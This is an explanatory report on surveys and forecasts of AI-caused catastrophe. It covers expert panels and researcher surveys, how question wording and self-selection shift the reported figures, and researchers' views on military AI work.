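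### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The most recent probabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports answers given in May and June 2026 by a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would be more than 800 million people. By comparison, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) set its threshold for security professionals at 10 million deaths.

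The panel gave its forecasts under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe were:

| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

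The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which matches the figures for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that the risk rises because fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into adopting protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

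This is in tension with the Expert Survey, where researchers moved their dates thirteen years earlier but did not become more worried. The panel members had to consider a slow scenario and a rapid one explicitly, which invites them to give different numbers, while the Expert Survey's respondents answered about the future as they pictured it. The panel's method is better at showing how people think speed affects risk, but its figures only become an overall forecast when combined with a view about which scenario is more likely.

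The institute also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15 per cent chance of one by 2100. The institute then divided each respondent's estimate of the AI-related risk by their estimate of the total risk. The median share was 67 per cent with rapid progress and about 30 per cent with slow progress.

These shares imply that the experts saw fast AI as an addition to the other dangers. With rapid progress, AI accounts for 10 points of a total risk of 15 per cent, leaving 5 for everything else. With slow progress, if AI's 2 per cent is about 30 per cent of the total, the total is about 6.7 per cent, which again leaves nearly 5. This calculation is rough because medians do not have to add up, but it suggests that the experts either did not expect powerful AI to do much to prevent pandemics or wars, or expected it to prevent some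 and cause others.

Some panel members doubted that the division between AI and non-AI risks makes sense. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others saw the main non-AI dangers as large risks in their own right. Two members could therefore agree on the probability of nuclear war but disagree on whether to count it as an AI risk.

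### Where a war would be counted

The median answers to the Expert Survey's three extinction questions set neither an upper nor a lower limit on the chance of an AI-caused nuclear war. A researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance that an AI system will raise a false alarm this century and set off a nuclear war can answer zero to all three questions if they expect most people to survive and rebuild. Another might answer 50 per cent because of runaway AI systems, yet think an AI-caused nuclear war almost impossible.

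The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is better suited to nuclear war, since an all-out exchange and the famine after it could reach its threshold of killing a tenth of humanity. But the forecast covers catastrophes "directly caused by AI", so forecasters must decide whether to count a war that a leader ordered after an AI's false alarm. The word "decisions" left a similar ambiguity in the Metasurvey. The threshold is far too high for conventional war. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the world's population and would not have counted, so a war between drone fleets almost certainly wouldn't either.

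Military systems do come up when the Forecasting Research Institute asks about a much less severe outcome, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. A single mistaken strike on an apartment block would count if it killed 50 people. The median expert gave such an event a 62 per cent chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70 per cent. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. The published summary gives no separate probability for the military cases.

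*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to estimating the risk from weapons. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. In late 2025, its 272 participants rated 24 risks. They judged "weapons & cyberattacks" more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results within five years, even with practical measures to reduce the risk. This seems to conflict with the panel's 1 per cent or less by 2030, but here a catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A cyberattack that shut down banks for a month without killing anyone might qualify, and would be counted in the same category as a war.

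Asking for the cause would help only if war were one of the options. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 AI models the Expert Survey's question and had each choose the most likely primary cause from four options: loss of control, competitive pressures, organisational failures and malicious use. If two states rushed AI into their warning systems and a false alarm started a nuclear war between them, that war could fit at least two of these options.

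## How question wording changes the answer

Question wording can change a survey result by many points even when respondents' opinions are the same. Three surveys whose results seem to conflict asked different kinds of question. In 2022, 36 per cent of NLP researchers called a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible. In 2023, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 per cent. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and about 3 per cent named existential risk.

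Survey researchers test wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. Most of these experiments asked members of the public about topics far from AI, so they are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size among AI researchers.

### Asking people to agree

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, a habit called acquiescence. To measure it, researchers give one group a statement and another group its opposite. The political scientists Hill and Roberts, for example, asked some Americans whether Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump and others whether he had not endorsed him. Without acquiescence, the share of the first group who accepted the claim would match the share of the second group who rejected its denial. Across a set of such claims, the first share averaged about 15 percentage points higher.

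*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes a repeat of this experiment in 2025. The gap was about 12 points on the original commercial survey platform, but about 5 on a panel known for better respondents. The most likely reason is that the first platform had more people who were careless or lying about who they were. On the better panel, acquiescence was unrelated to education, so having a doctorate probably doesn't make people less prone to it.

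These gaps allow a rough correction to the 36 per cent figure. If acquiescence is equally strong for a statement and its opposite, each version overstates agreement by half the gap. A 5-point gap would put the true figure at 33 or 34 per cent, and a 15-point gap at 28 or 29. The smaller correction seems more likely for people answering about their own field. But people may be most likely to agree when they have never thought about a question, which was probably true of some NLP researchers here.

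The Metasurvey's other results also limit how much acquiescence there can have been. Only 17 per cent of those who took a side agreed that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, so at most 17 per cent of them can have been agreeing with everything. Acquiescence may have been stronger in the 2025 survey, where at least a fifth of experts agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks are overstated. A person can consistently believe both, but an acquiescent respondent would also agree with both.

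Instead of asking whether respondents agree, surveyors can ask "How plausible is it?" and offer answers from "not at all" to "extremely". Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, tested this kind of rewrite on representative samples and found that the agree-disagree versions gave answers of much lower quality. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015), however, found little evidence that such rewriting improves the data. Even if Saris and colleagues are right, low quality mostly means that the answers are a noisy measure of opinion, which doesn't show whether 36 per cent is too high or too low.

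### Leaving out the middle option

The survey of NLP researchers did not offer "neither agree nor disagree" as an answer. People who would have chosen it had to agree, disagree or opt out, and the effect on the 36 per cent depends on which they did.

In *Neither agree nor disagree*, Kankaraš and Capecchi (2024) had about 1,600 Americans rate personality statements twice, once with a neutral answer available and once without. When the neutral answer was missing, more than 90 per cent of the people who had chosen it moved to plain "agree" or "disagree" rather than a more extreme answer. On statements where most respondents leaned one way, they tended to lean the same way.

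If NLP researchers behaved like this, most of the undecided would have joined the majority, who disagreed that a catastrophe was plausible. Leaving out the middle option would then have slightly lowered the share who agreed. But describing your own personality is a different task from judging whether a disaster is plausible, and older experiments on political questions are inconclusive. *Middle alternatives revisited* reviews four of them. Removing the middle option hardly changed the balance between the sides in two of the experiments, and shifted it slightly in the other two, but not in a consistent direction.

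A middle option can also change the headline figure without anyone changing their mind. If 20 of every 100 NLP researchers had chosen one, drawn proportionally from both sides, agreement would have fallen from 36 per cent to 29. In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers whether AGI is inevitable, and 51 per cent agreed, 24 per cent disagreed and 25 per cent said neither. If they had counted only the people who took a side, they could have reported 68 per cent agreement.

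Many people who choose the middle option in a survey question have no opinion. *Middle alternatives revisited* describes a 2008 British survey about the European Commission, nanotechnology and genetically modified food, in which interviewers asked everyone who answered "neither" what they meant. Depending on the subject, 69 to 84 per cent had no opinion, and 13 to 26 per cent held a middle view. Among people without an opinion, those who said they were interested in the subject were especially likely to answer "neither" rather than say so, presumably because they felt they ought to have an opinion.

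AI researchers are under the same pressure to give an opinion when they answer questions about AI. The Metasurvey let them say they were insufficiently informed, but not everyone without a view chooses an option like this. Boise State University's *Rating scales with or without a midpoint* reports a 2005 experiment by Johns in which 26.6 per cent of people chose "neither" when they could, but only 7 per cent chose "no opinion" when that was offered instead. So some NLP researchers on each side of the catastrophe question probably had no view until they had to give one.

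Survey researchers still disagree on whether to include a middle option. *Should Survey Likert Scales Include Neutral Response Categories?* (2024), a randomised experiment by RAND on a survey of teachers, favours including one in new questionnaires.

### "Plausible", "possible" and "could"

People attach very different numbers to the same words about likelihood. In a 1990 study by Mosteller and Youtz, described in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019), respondents agreed that "impossible" meant a chance of around 3 per cent or less. But some took "possible" literally, as anything from 0 to 100 per cent, while others took it to mean barely possible.

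"Could" is also imprecise. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski describes a quiz in which people saw pairs of phrases, picked the likelier one in each pair, and later gave each phrase a number for its likelihood. They split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was likelier. Some people's choices contradicted their own numbers, and some reversed a choice when they saw the same pair again in the opposite order. People therefore interpret these phrases differently from one another, and one person's interpretation can change within a few minutes.

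The catastrophe statement contained both "plausible" and "could". "Plausible" is probably at least as open to interpretation as "possible", since it can also describe a coherent story, regardless of its probability.

The vagueness also affects what disagreement means. Someone who reads "plausible" as "there is some chance" and disagrees is putting the risk near zero, but someone who reads it as "fairly likely" can disagree and still put the risk at 20 per cent, four times the median in the Expert Survey. The 64 per cent who disagreed therefore do not all dismiss the danger.

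### Comparing the disaster to a nuclear war

Fewer respondents should agree with a question that compares the outcome to all-out nuclear war than with one that describes a milder catastrophe. Severity affected the estimates of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who gave a much smaller AI-driven disaster a far higher probability than one that kills a tenth of humanity.

The threshold also varies between respondents, because the NLP researchers had to estimate for themselves how bad an all-out nuclear war would be. A respondent who pictures only the explosions will accept a much smaller disaster as "at least as bad" than one who also counts a worldwide famine.

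A vivid comparison can also affect answers by suggesting a cause, as it did for the NLP researchers who commented on the "big red button". In the Expert Survey, naming loss of control as the cause raised the median. Mentioning nuclear war could raise the answers of people who find an accidental war believable and lower the answers of people who find it absurd, so the net effect is hard to guess. A surveyor could measure it by giving the nuclear comparison to half of a sample and a death toll to the other half.

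### Setting a deadline

A shorter deadline should produce a lower probability. If the risk is the same every year and comes to 5 per cent over a century, then over t years it is

risk = 1 − 0.95^(t/100)

which is about 1.5 per cent for thirty years and 0.5 per cent for ten. The yearly risk from AI is unlikely to be constant, but any sensible answer has to shrink as the period does.

The 100-year limit in the Expert Survey made little difference to the answers, but it was a weak test because a century is long enough to contain most of the AI developments people can imagine. Comparing a 10-year limit with a 100-year limit would be a better test.

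Respondents may notice a deadline more when they can compare it with others. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts answered for three dates and gave much higher probabilities for the later ones. The Metasurvey gave only one deadline, "this century", so those words probably had little effect on the answers. A newspaper that dropped them would misrepresent the result less than one that dropped "plausible".

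### Offering a list or leaving a blank

O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers many questions that pollsters had already put to the British public, so that they could compare the two groups. According to the first report of the results, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), 4,260 researchers took part. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks, 33 per cent saw about as many of each, and 9 per cent saw more risks. Even so, four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent said it should.

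The UCL team asked researchers to choose concerns from a list and to write an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Misinformation was the top concern on the list, chosen by 77 per cent, but it appeared in only 8.8 per cent of the written answers. Use of personal data without consent was chosen by 65 per cent, while privacy, the nearest written category, made up 4.0 per cent of the written answers. Increased cybercrime was chosen by 59 per cent, but fraud and security together made up only about 2 per cent of the written answers.

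A list reminds people of risks they would not otherwise have thought of, and it lets them choose several, whereas the written question asked for one. The UCL results don't show how much each difference affected the answers. They do show that a risk can concern three-quarters of a group and still be the greatest worry of fewer than one in ten, so a score of 3 per cent for existential risk may not mean that few respondents are concerned about it.

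Of the 4,260 researchers, 3,718 wrote something. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, explains how the team sorted the answers. After experimenting with automated methods, Karanam did most of the coding by hand, which involved subjective judgement. An answer could receive up to three codes, and the percentages add up to about 137. The full table has fifty categories, including one for "nothing" and one for answers that made no sense. These are the four largest, along with others that bear on catastrophe or war:

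| Category | Share of answers | What an answer in it was about |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Harm by "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" |
| Misuse | 9.9% | A powerful tool in the wrong hands |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | Fake news and videos that influence voters |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | Mass unemployment among white-collar workers |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | High-stakes decisions by AI that may not share our interests |
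| Existential risk | 3.4% | Rogue AI and human extinction |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | AGI |
| Human in the loop | 1.9% | Handing important decisions to algorithms |
| Safety | 1.6% | AGI arriving before people are ready for it |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Humans losing agency as AI grows more capable |
| Geopolitics | 0.2% | A new cold war with many conflicts |

Karanam calls the results a "clear corrective" to media hype about existential risk, noting that this risk did not reach the top ten. The ranking depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. The Expert Survey treated extinction and severe disempowerment as a single outcome, but here they are separate categories, as are alignment, safety and advanced AI. Together, these five categories cover between 4 and 12 per cent of the answers, depending on how many answers received more than one of the codes. At 12 per cent, a combined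 category would have ranked first. But combining the categories for worries about use would also produce a larger one, since nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

Answers also varied with researchers' expectations about AGI. Among those who think AGI is inevitable, 5 per cent mentioned existential risk or alignment and 2 per cent mentioned hype. Among those who do not, the figures were 1 and 10 per cent.

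The table has no category for war or weapons, and the roughly seven people whose answers fell under geopolitics were not the only ones worried about military AI. The answer about "armed forces" in the first row is under malicious use, although Karanam's description of that category covers harm by "members of the public or criminals", which doesn't include armies. The person who wrote it said they were not worried about a superintelligent AI going rogue, only about how people would use much less intelligent systems.

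Other military worries could fall under "misuse", or under "human in the loop" if they concerned a machine choosing targets. Karanam adds that few respondents who wrote about misuse said who would do it or how. Counting the mentions of war would require rereading the 3,718 answers, and the count would still miss respondents who had war in mind but wrote only "misuse".

The UCL team came closest to asking directly about military AI when they asked how government funding for AI should change in various areas. O'Donovan and colleagues report clear preferences for healthcare and education and "much weaker enthusiasm for military AI". This is a useful sign of researchers' priorities, but weak evidence of their views on catastrophe. A researcher might oppose more military funding because they fear an accidental war, object to weapons on principle, or would rather spend the money on hospitals.

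### How 36, 5 and 3 per cent can all be true

Imagine 100 researchers who are thinking about exactly the same catastrophe. Each gives it one of five probabilities:

| Chance of catastrophe | Researchers who give it | Share who agree if "plausible" means at least this chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | – |
| 1% | 20 | 80% |
| 5% | 24 | 60% |
| 10% | 20 | 36% |
| 25% | 16 | 16% |

The researchers' median estimate is 5 per cent and the mean is 7.4 per cent. If they all take "plausible" to mean a chance of at least 10 per cent, 36 agree that the catastrophe is plausible. With a threshold of 5 per cent, 60 agree, and with 1 per cent, 80 do. In practice, each researcher would have their own threshold. If half the researchers in each row used 1 per cent and the other half used 25 per cent, 48 would agree, but those who disagreed about whether the catastrophe was plausible would rarely be disagreeing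 about AI.

If a survey then asked the same 100 people for their greatest worry, perhaps three of the 16 who gave a 25 per cent chance would name the catastrophe. The other 13 would take it just as seriously, but misinformation or job losses may trouble them more because they are already happening. A surveyor could then truthfully report that 36 per cent of these researchers find a catastrophe plausible, that their median estimate is 5 per cent, and that 3 per cent worry about it most.

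The example shows that the three figures need not conflict, but wording may not explain the whole difference between the real surveys. Those surveys covered different populations: NLP researchers in 2022, researchers who had published at six AI venues in 2023, and a broader group of AI researchers in 2024. One survey asked about a nuclear-scale catastrophe, which most of humanity could survive, another asked about extinction, and the UCL team named no event. ChatGPT also came out between the first survey and the second. Some of the gap may therefore reflect real differences of opinion between the groups who answered.

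## Who answers, and how far the results can be generalised

How far a survey's results apply to a whole field depends partly on how the surveyors found their respondents. The three teams that surveyed NLP researchers, conference authors and preprint authors found their respondents in very different ways.

### One open call and two mass mailings

Michael and colleagues recruited respondents for their 2022 survey of NLP researchers through an open call. They emailed members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society, and handed out flyers and stickers at its conference in Dublin. They also posted on Twitter, WeChat and the Slack channels of several labs, and wrote individually to 568 authors who had published at least eight qualifying papers since 2019. They promised to donate $10 to a charity for each respondent.

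Nobody knows how many people saw these invitations, so the survey has no response rate in the strict sense. Michael and colleagues report a rate of 5 per cent, which is the 327 respondents in the target population divided by the 6,323 people whose publications qualified them for it. Some of those people may never have heard of the survey.

Thirty-seven per cent of the respondents came through Twitter, 21 per cent through the ACL's email and only 3 per cent through the conference. Michael and colleagues think Twitter is probably one of the largest sources of bias in their sample. They add that this may not matter much for one of their aims, studying how NLP researchers see one another, since researchers form many of those impressions on Twitter. That is a fair defence of the meta-questions, but the bias still matters when estimating what share of the field finds a nuclear-scale catastrophe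 plausible.

The sample was also heavily American. The United States accounted for 58 per cent of respondents but only 35 per cent of ACL members, while China accounted for 3 per cent of respondents and 9 per cent of members. India and Japan each accounted for about 1 per cent of respondents and 5 per cent of members. ACL membership is only a rough basis for comparison, because a person can join without having published two papers.

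Some answers in this survey differed greatly by region. Among American respondents, 61 per cent agreed that language models could understand language, against 31 per cent of Europeans. The paper mentions no such gap for the catastrophe statement. If Americans and everyone else differed by 30 points there too, cutting the Americans' weight from 58 to 35 per cent would move the 36 per cent result by 0.23 × 30, or about 7 points. The excess of Americans could therefore distort the result noticeably, but not by itself turn a minority view into a majority one.

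For the 2023 Expert Survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at six AI venues, found addresses for 20,066 of them, and sent each person a private link and at least four reminders. In a pilot, people offered $50 answered at a substantially higher rate than people offered nothing, so the researchers offered everyone $50. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

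The UCL team, O'Donovan and colleagues, drew their sample from the broadest group. They listed all 165,226 people who wrote 43,325 AI-related papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, then invited 99,516 of them at random and offered no payment. The list includes social scientists who study AI and researchers in other sciences who only use it.

| | NLP survey, 2022 | Expert Survey, 2023 | UCL survey, 2024 |
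|---|---|---|---|
| People the team wanted to describe | 6,323 | about 21,800 | 165,226 |
| Invitation | Open call | 20,066 personal emails | 99,516 personal emails |
| Reward | $10 to charity | $50 | None |
| Answers analysed | 327 | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Answers as a share of the first row | 5% | 13% | 3% |

Smaller surveys have mostly followed the second model. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 authors from leading AI and machine-learning conferences. The 2025 survey in which 77 per cent of experts said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks was sent to 1,090 people, and about a tenth answered. It deliberately included AI safety researchers, who work on such risks.

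### Why one survey has two response rates

O'Donovan and colleagues put their response rate at 7.6 per cent. Grace, writing for AI Impacts, puts it at 4 per cent. Both figures are right, because they count different things:

| Questionnaires | Number | Share of the 99,516 invitations |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Finished | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Used in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues counted partly completed questionnaires, using a standard formula from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters. Grace's team counted only the questionnaires it analysed.

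Grace also objects that the UCL team apparently discarded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues explain that they kept only those whose respondents had clicked "yes" on the consent form. This presumably accounts for the missing 1,058, though it is odd that so many people would finish a survey without giving consent.

Grace contrasts UCL's response rate of 4 per cent with the Expert Survey's 15 per cent, which overstates the gap. The 15 per cent figure includes people who stopped partway and excludes 1,607 invitations that bounced. Counting only finished questionnaires and dividing by every invitation sent gives about 13 per cent for the Expert Survey and about 5 per cent for UCL's.

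None of these rates is unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 per cent. That analysis would predict a rate of only about 10 per cent for a mailing list as long as theirs. A higher rate also does not guarantee a better sample. AAPOR's *Response Rates Overview* (2022) describes the relationship between response rates and survey quality as much less clear than it used to be.

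### How far off the 36 per cent could be

For a random sample of researchers who all answered, the usual formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(A × (1 − A) ÷ n)

where A is the share who agreed, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95 per cent confidence. With A = 0.36 and n = 327, the margin is 0.052, so the true share would probably lie between 31 and 41 per cent. (This and the calculations below treat all 327 as having taken a side, although a few did not.)

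But the respondents chose themselves. The most cautious approach is to assume nothing whatever about the people who did not answer. Perhaps all of them would have disagreed, or perhaps all of them would have agreed:

lowest possible share = r × A

highest possible share = r × A + (1 − r)

Here r is the proportion of the target population who answered, 327 ÷ 6,323, or 0.052. The share could be anywhere from about 2 per cent to about 97 per cent, a range that is indisputable but far too wide to be useful.

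To narrow it, one has to guess how strongly a researcher's opinion affected their willingness to answer. Of every 100 respondents, 36 agreed and 64 disagreed. Suppose researchers who find a catastrophe plausible were twice as likely to take the survey. Each of the 36 then stands for only half as many colleagues as each of the 64, so they should count as 18, and the true share is 18 ÷ (18 + 64), or 22 per cent. If those researchers were half as likely to answer, the 36 should count as 72, and the true share is 72 ÷ (72 + 64), or 53 per cent. In general,

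true share = A ÷ (A + k × (1 − A))

where k is how many times as likely the concerned researchers were to answer. The same formula works for the Expert Survey, in which 47 per cent of those who saw the general version of the extinction question gave a probability of at least 10 per cent:

| Concerned researchers were | NLP survey (36% observed) | Expert Survey (47% observed) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as likely to answer | 16% | 23% |
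| 2 times as likely | 22% | 31% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 27% | 37% |
| Equally likely | 36% | 47% |
| Two-thirds as likely | 46% | 57% |
| Half as likely | 53% | 64% |

When so few people answer a survey, a difference of a few percentage points in response rates can make one group twice as likely to answer as another. If 22 per cent of the 6,323 NLP researchers actually find a catastrophe plausible, the survey result would still be 36 per cent if about 8.5 per cent of that group answered and 4.2 per cent of the other researchers did.

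The true share of researchers who find a catastrophe plausible would be as low as 10 per cent only if they were about five times as likely to answer as the rest. If those who disagree were 1.8 times as likely to answer, the field would be split evenly, and any larger difference would mean that a majority find a catastrophe plausible.

In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the Expert Survey, one reader argued that it would be surprising if opinions about risk changed response rates by a factor of two or three, because they are only indirectly connected with answering an email about progress in AI. If such a loose connection could double the response rate, many other traits should do the same, and they can't all have large effects at once. The largest differences in response rate between demographic groups were about 1.5 times. The reader suggested that a reported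 40 per cent might really be 30 or 50, which is what the formula gives for a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

This argument is stronger for the Expert Survey, with its private links and vague invitation, than for a survey that spread through Twitter. But only one of the Twitter survey's 32 statements was about catastrophe, so few people can have taken part because of it. The bigger risk is that the survey attracted people who enjoy arguing about where AI is heading, and that such people take dramatic outcomes more seriously. A factor of 1.5 still seems a reasonable guess, and would put the true share of NLP researchers between 27 and 46 per cent.

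### Evidence about the people who stayed away

The Expert Survey is the only one of the three that checked who had not answered. Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and gathered what public information they could find about each. People who worked in industry were 61 per cent as likely to respond as the average person invited. The figure was 66 per cent for women, 69 per cent for researchers with at least 1,000 citations, and 84 per cent for people in Asia.

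Most of these imbalances seem to have had little effect on the results. Respondents in industry and academia both gave a median probability of 5 per cent for extinction or severe disempowerment. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a median of 10 per cent, so including more of them might have raised the overall estimate slightly.

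These checks cover only public information about researchers, which rarely includes their views on human extinction. Grace therefore offers two further arguments. Few people dropped out once they had started the survey, and the median answer was also 5 per cent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on the survey because they were worried about AI.

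Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9 per cent, but they did not raise the headline median, which is the same without them. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents chose the top answer for how much they had thought about the subject, which gave having a particular interest in it as an example. Even if all of them had given extinction at least a 10 per cent chance, removing them would lower the share of respondents who did so from 47 to about 41 per cent.

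The survey's results do not depend on activists. Grace's evidence does less to rule out the possibility that sceptics declined to take part, because it compares respondents only with each other. A researcher who regards all speculation about the future of AI as a waste of time will probably delete an email about "the future of AI progress", whether or not it mentions risk, and would probably give a very low probability of extinction. Respondents who had thought little about the subject aren't a good substitute for such researchers.

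According to Scientific American, at least one prominent sceptic, Thomas Dietterich, read the questions and declined to take part. He thinks they assume an existential-risk outlook. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't respond to her invitation because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that surveys like this attract junior people with less email to answer, and the low response rate among highly cited researchers fits that.

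It would take about 2,500 researchers like Dietterich, or one in six of those who did not answer, to bring the median below 5 per cent. When Grace and colleagues asked about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at everything, 57.8 per cent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Suppose some of the people who did not answer would have said zero, and the rest would have answered as the respondents did. The median would then fall below 5 per cent only if those who would have said zero made up more than 13.5 per cent of everyone invited.

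Grace estimates that only about 15 per cent of people who look at the questions leave without answering any, which comes to roughly 500 people. That is too few to pull the median down alone. People who never opened the survey could make up the difference, but very little is known about them. In 2024, Grace's team gave people a link through which they could explain why they didn't want to take part. Only twelve out of tens of thousands used it, and two of those said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. That is one in six, the proportion needed to lower the median, but twelve volunteers are much too few to support a conclusion.

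O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL did not compare respondents with non-respondents, but they assume some self-selection, because people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be typical. Self-selection makes less difference in absolute terms to their best-known result, that about 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. If those researchers were twice as likely as others to answer, the true figure is about 2 per cent, and if they were half as likely, it is about 7 per cent, which is still a small minority.

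### Asking only people who are already worried

Estimates can be high when people are in the sample because they are concerned about AI risk. In a February 2026 survey, the organisers of a summit for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. Their median was 25 per cent and their mean 34 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 14 to 50 per cent. Their lowest answer, 5 per cent, was the same as the median among AI researchers in the Expert Survey.

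The question didn't mention AI, so some of this probability comes from other causes. One respondent wrote that most of their estimate came from the indirect effects of technological advances, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Still, the figures are surely high mainly because of who was surveyed. People who consider the risk negligible are unlikely to build careers on reducing it, and those who do are unlikely to be invited to the summit. A perfect response rate would not have corrected this bias, because the selection took place long before anyone sent out a questionnaire.

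The leaders could still be right. People who study floods for a living probably worry about floods more than their neighbours do, partly because worriers choose that career and partly because they know more about floods. The survey can't separate these two explanations. Grace and colleagues point out the same problem with the higher median among Expert Survey respondents who had thought a lot about the subject. Those respondents may have become more concerned by thinking about it, or they may have thought about it because they were already concerned.

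A small group like this has much less influence when it is part of a large sample. If all 59 leaders had joined the 1,321 researchers who answered the general extinction question in 2023, the mean would have risen from 16.2 to 17 per cent, and the median would have stayed below 10 per cent. AI safety researchers are therefore a minor problem in a broad survey of the field. Calling the 59 "AI experts" in a headline is seriously misleading, because it presents a number five times the broad survey's median as if it described the field as a whole.

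### Who is missing

All three samples are mostly academic. People in industry made up 22 per cent of the NLP respondents, and people in industry and government together made up 23 per cent of the UCL respondents. Where the surveyors compared academia and industry on extreme risks, they found little difference. Karanam, a member of the UCL team, reports that the share who named existential risk was about the same in universities and companies.

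"Industry" covers data scientists at a supermarket as well as staff at the handful of companies that build the most capable models. Staff at those companies can see systems that the public can't, but none of the surveys has a separate result for them. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that AI researchers may become harder to hear from as companies take over more of the field, because the companies' interests are likely to encourage secrecy.

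Mitchell also objects that the Expert Survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. A higher response rate would not solve this, because the problem is with the target population. The UCL list, which includes social scientists, probably covers more AI ethics researchers, and this may be one reason its respondents wrote so much about misuse and so little about extinction.

For questions about war, the most important group missing from the surveys is people who work on military AI. All three teams defined their target group by published papers, and classified work doesn't appear at conferences or on preprint servers. An engineer who spends a career on missile-warning software may never have published a paper that would qualify them. In the NLP survey, only about 13 respondents (4 per cent) worked for governments or non-profit organisations.

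The surveys also include few researchers in China. The NLP survey had about ten. The UCL survey had about 300, or 8 per cent of the 3,765 respondents who named a country, but its questionnaire was available only in English. The Expert Survey's high median among people who studied in Asia may be a sign that more Chinese respondents would raise its figures. The evidence is weak, because Asia also includes India, Japan and South Korea, and many of these respondents may have left the region after their first degree. None of the three papers gives separate results for researchers in Russia.

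These gaps matter most for questions about accidental war. Respondents in a sample made up mostly of US and European academics have little first-hand knowledge of how missile warning works in the United States, and less of how it works in Russia or China.

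## Surveys that ask directly about weapons and nuclear command

None of the three teams that ran the large surveys of AI researchers asked directly about weapons or nuclear command, though the UCL team asked a related question about funding for military AI. Others have put direct questions to machine learning researchers in 2019, US technology workers in 2020 and 2021, and US national-security professionals in 2026.

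### Which military work researchers object to

In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked machine learning researchers whether they supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on military or intelligence projects. Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 answered at least part of the questionnaire. Each respondent rated two of three kinds of work, picked at random:

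- lethal autonomous weapons
- surveillance technologies for intelligence agencies
- logistics algorithms for military storage and transport

Respondents answered on a scale from −2 ("strongly oppose") to 2 ("strongly support"). Those who opposed a kind of work then said what they would do if their own organisation took it on.

| Kind of work | Average answer | Strongly opposed | Opponents who would do nothing |
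|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% | under 1% |
| Surveillance | −0.3 | 20% | 4% |
| Logistics | 0.5 | 6% | 8% |

On average, researchers slightly supported the logistics work, even though they were told that the military might use these algorithms to move weapons as well as food. Many of them evidently objected less to helping the military than to building weapons that select human targets on their own.

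For each kind of work, most opponents said they would avoid the project, complain to a superior and sign a petition. On autonomous weapons, 42 per cent of opponents, or 31 per cent of everyone asked, said they would resign or threaten to. These figures imply that about 74 per cent of those asked opposed the work to some degree (31 ÷ 0.42). A quarter of everyone asked said they would speak out publicly.

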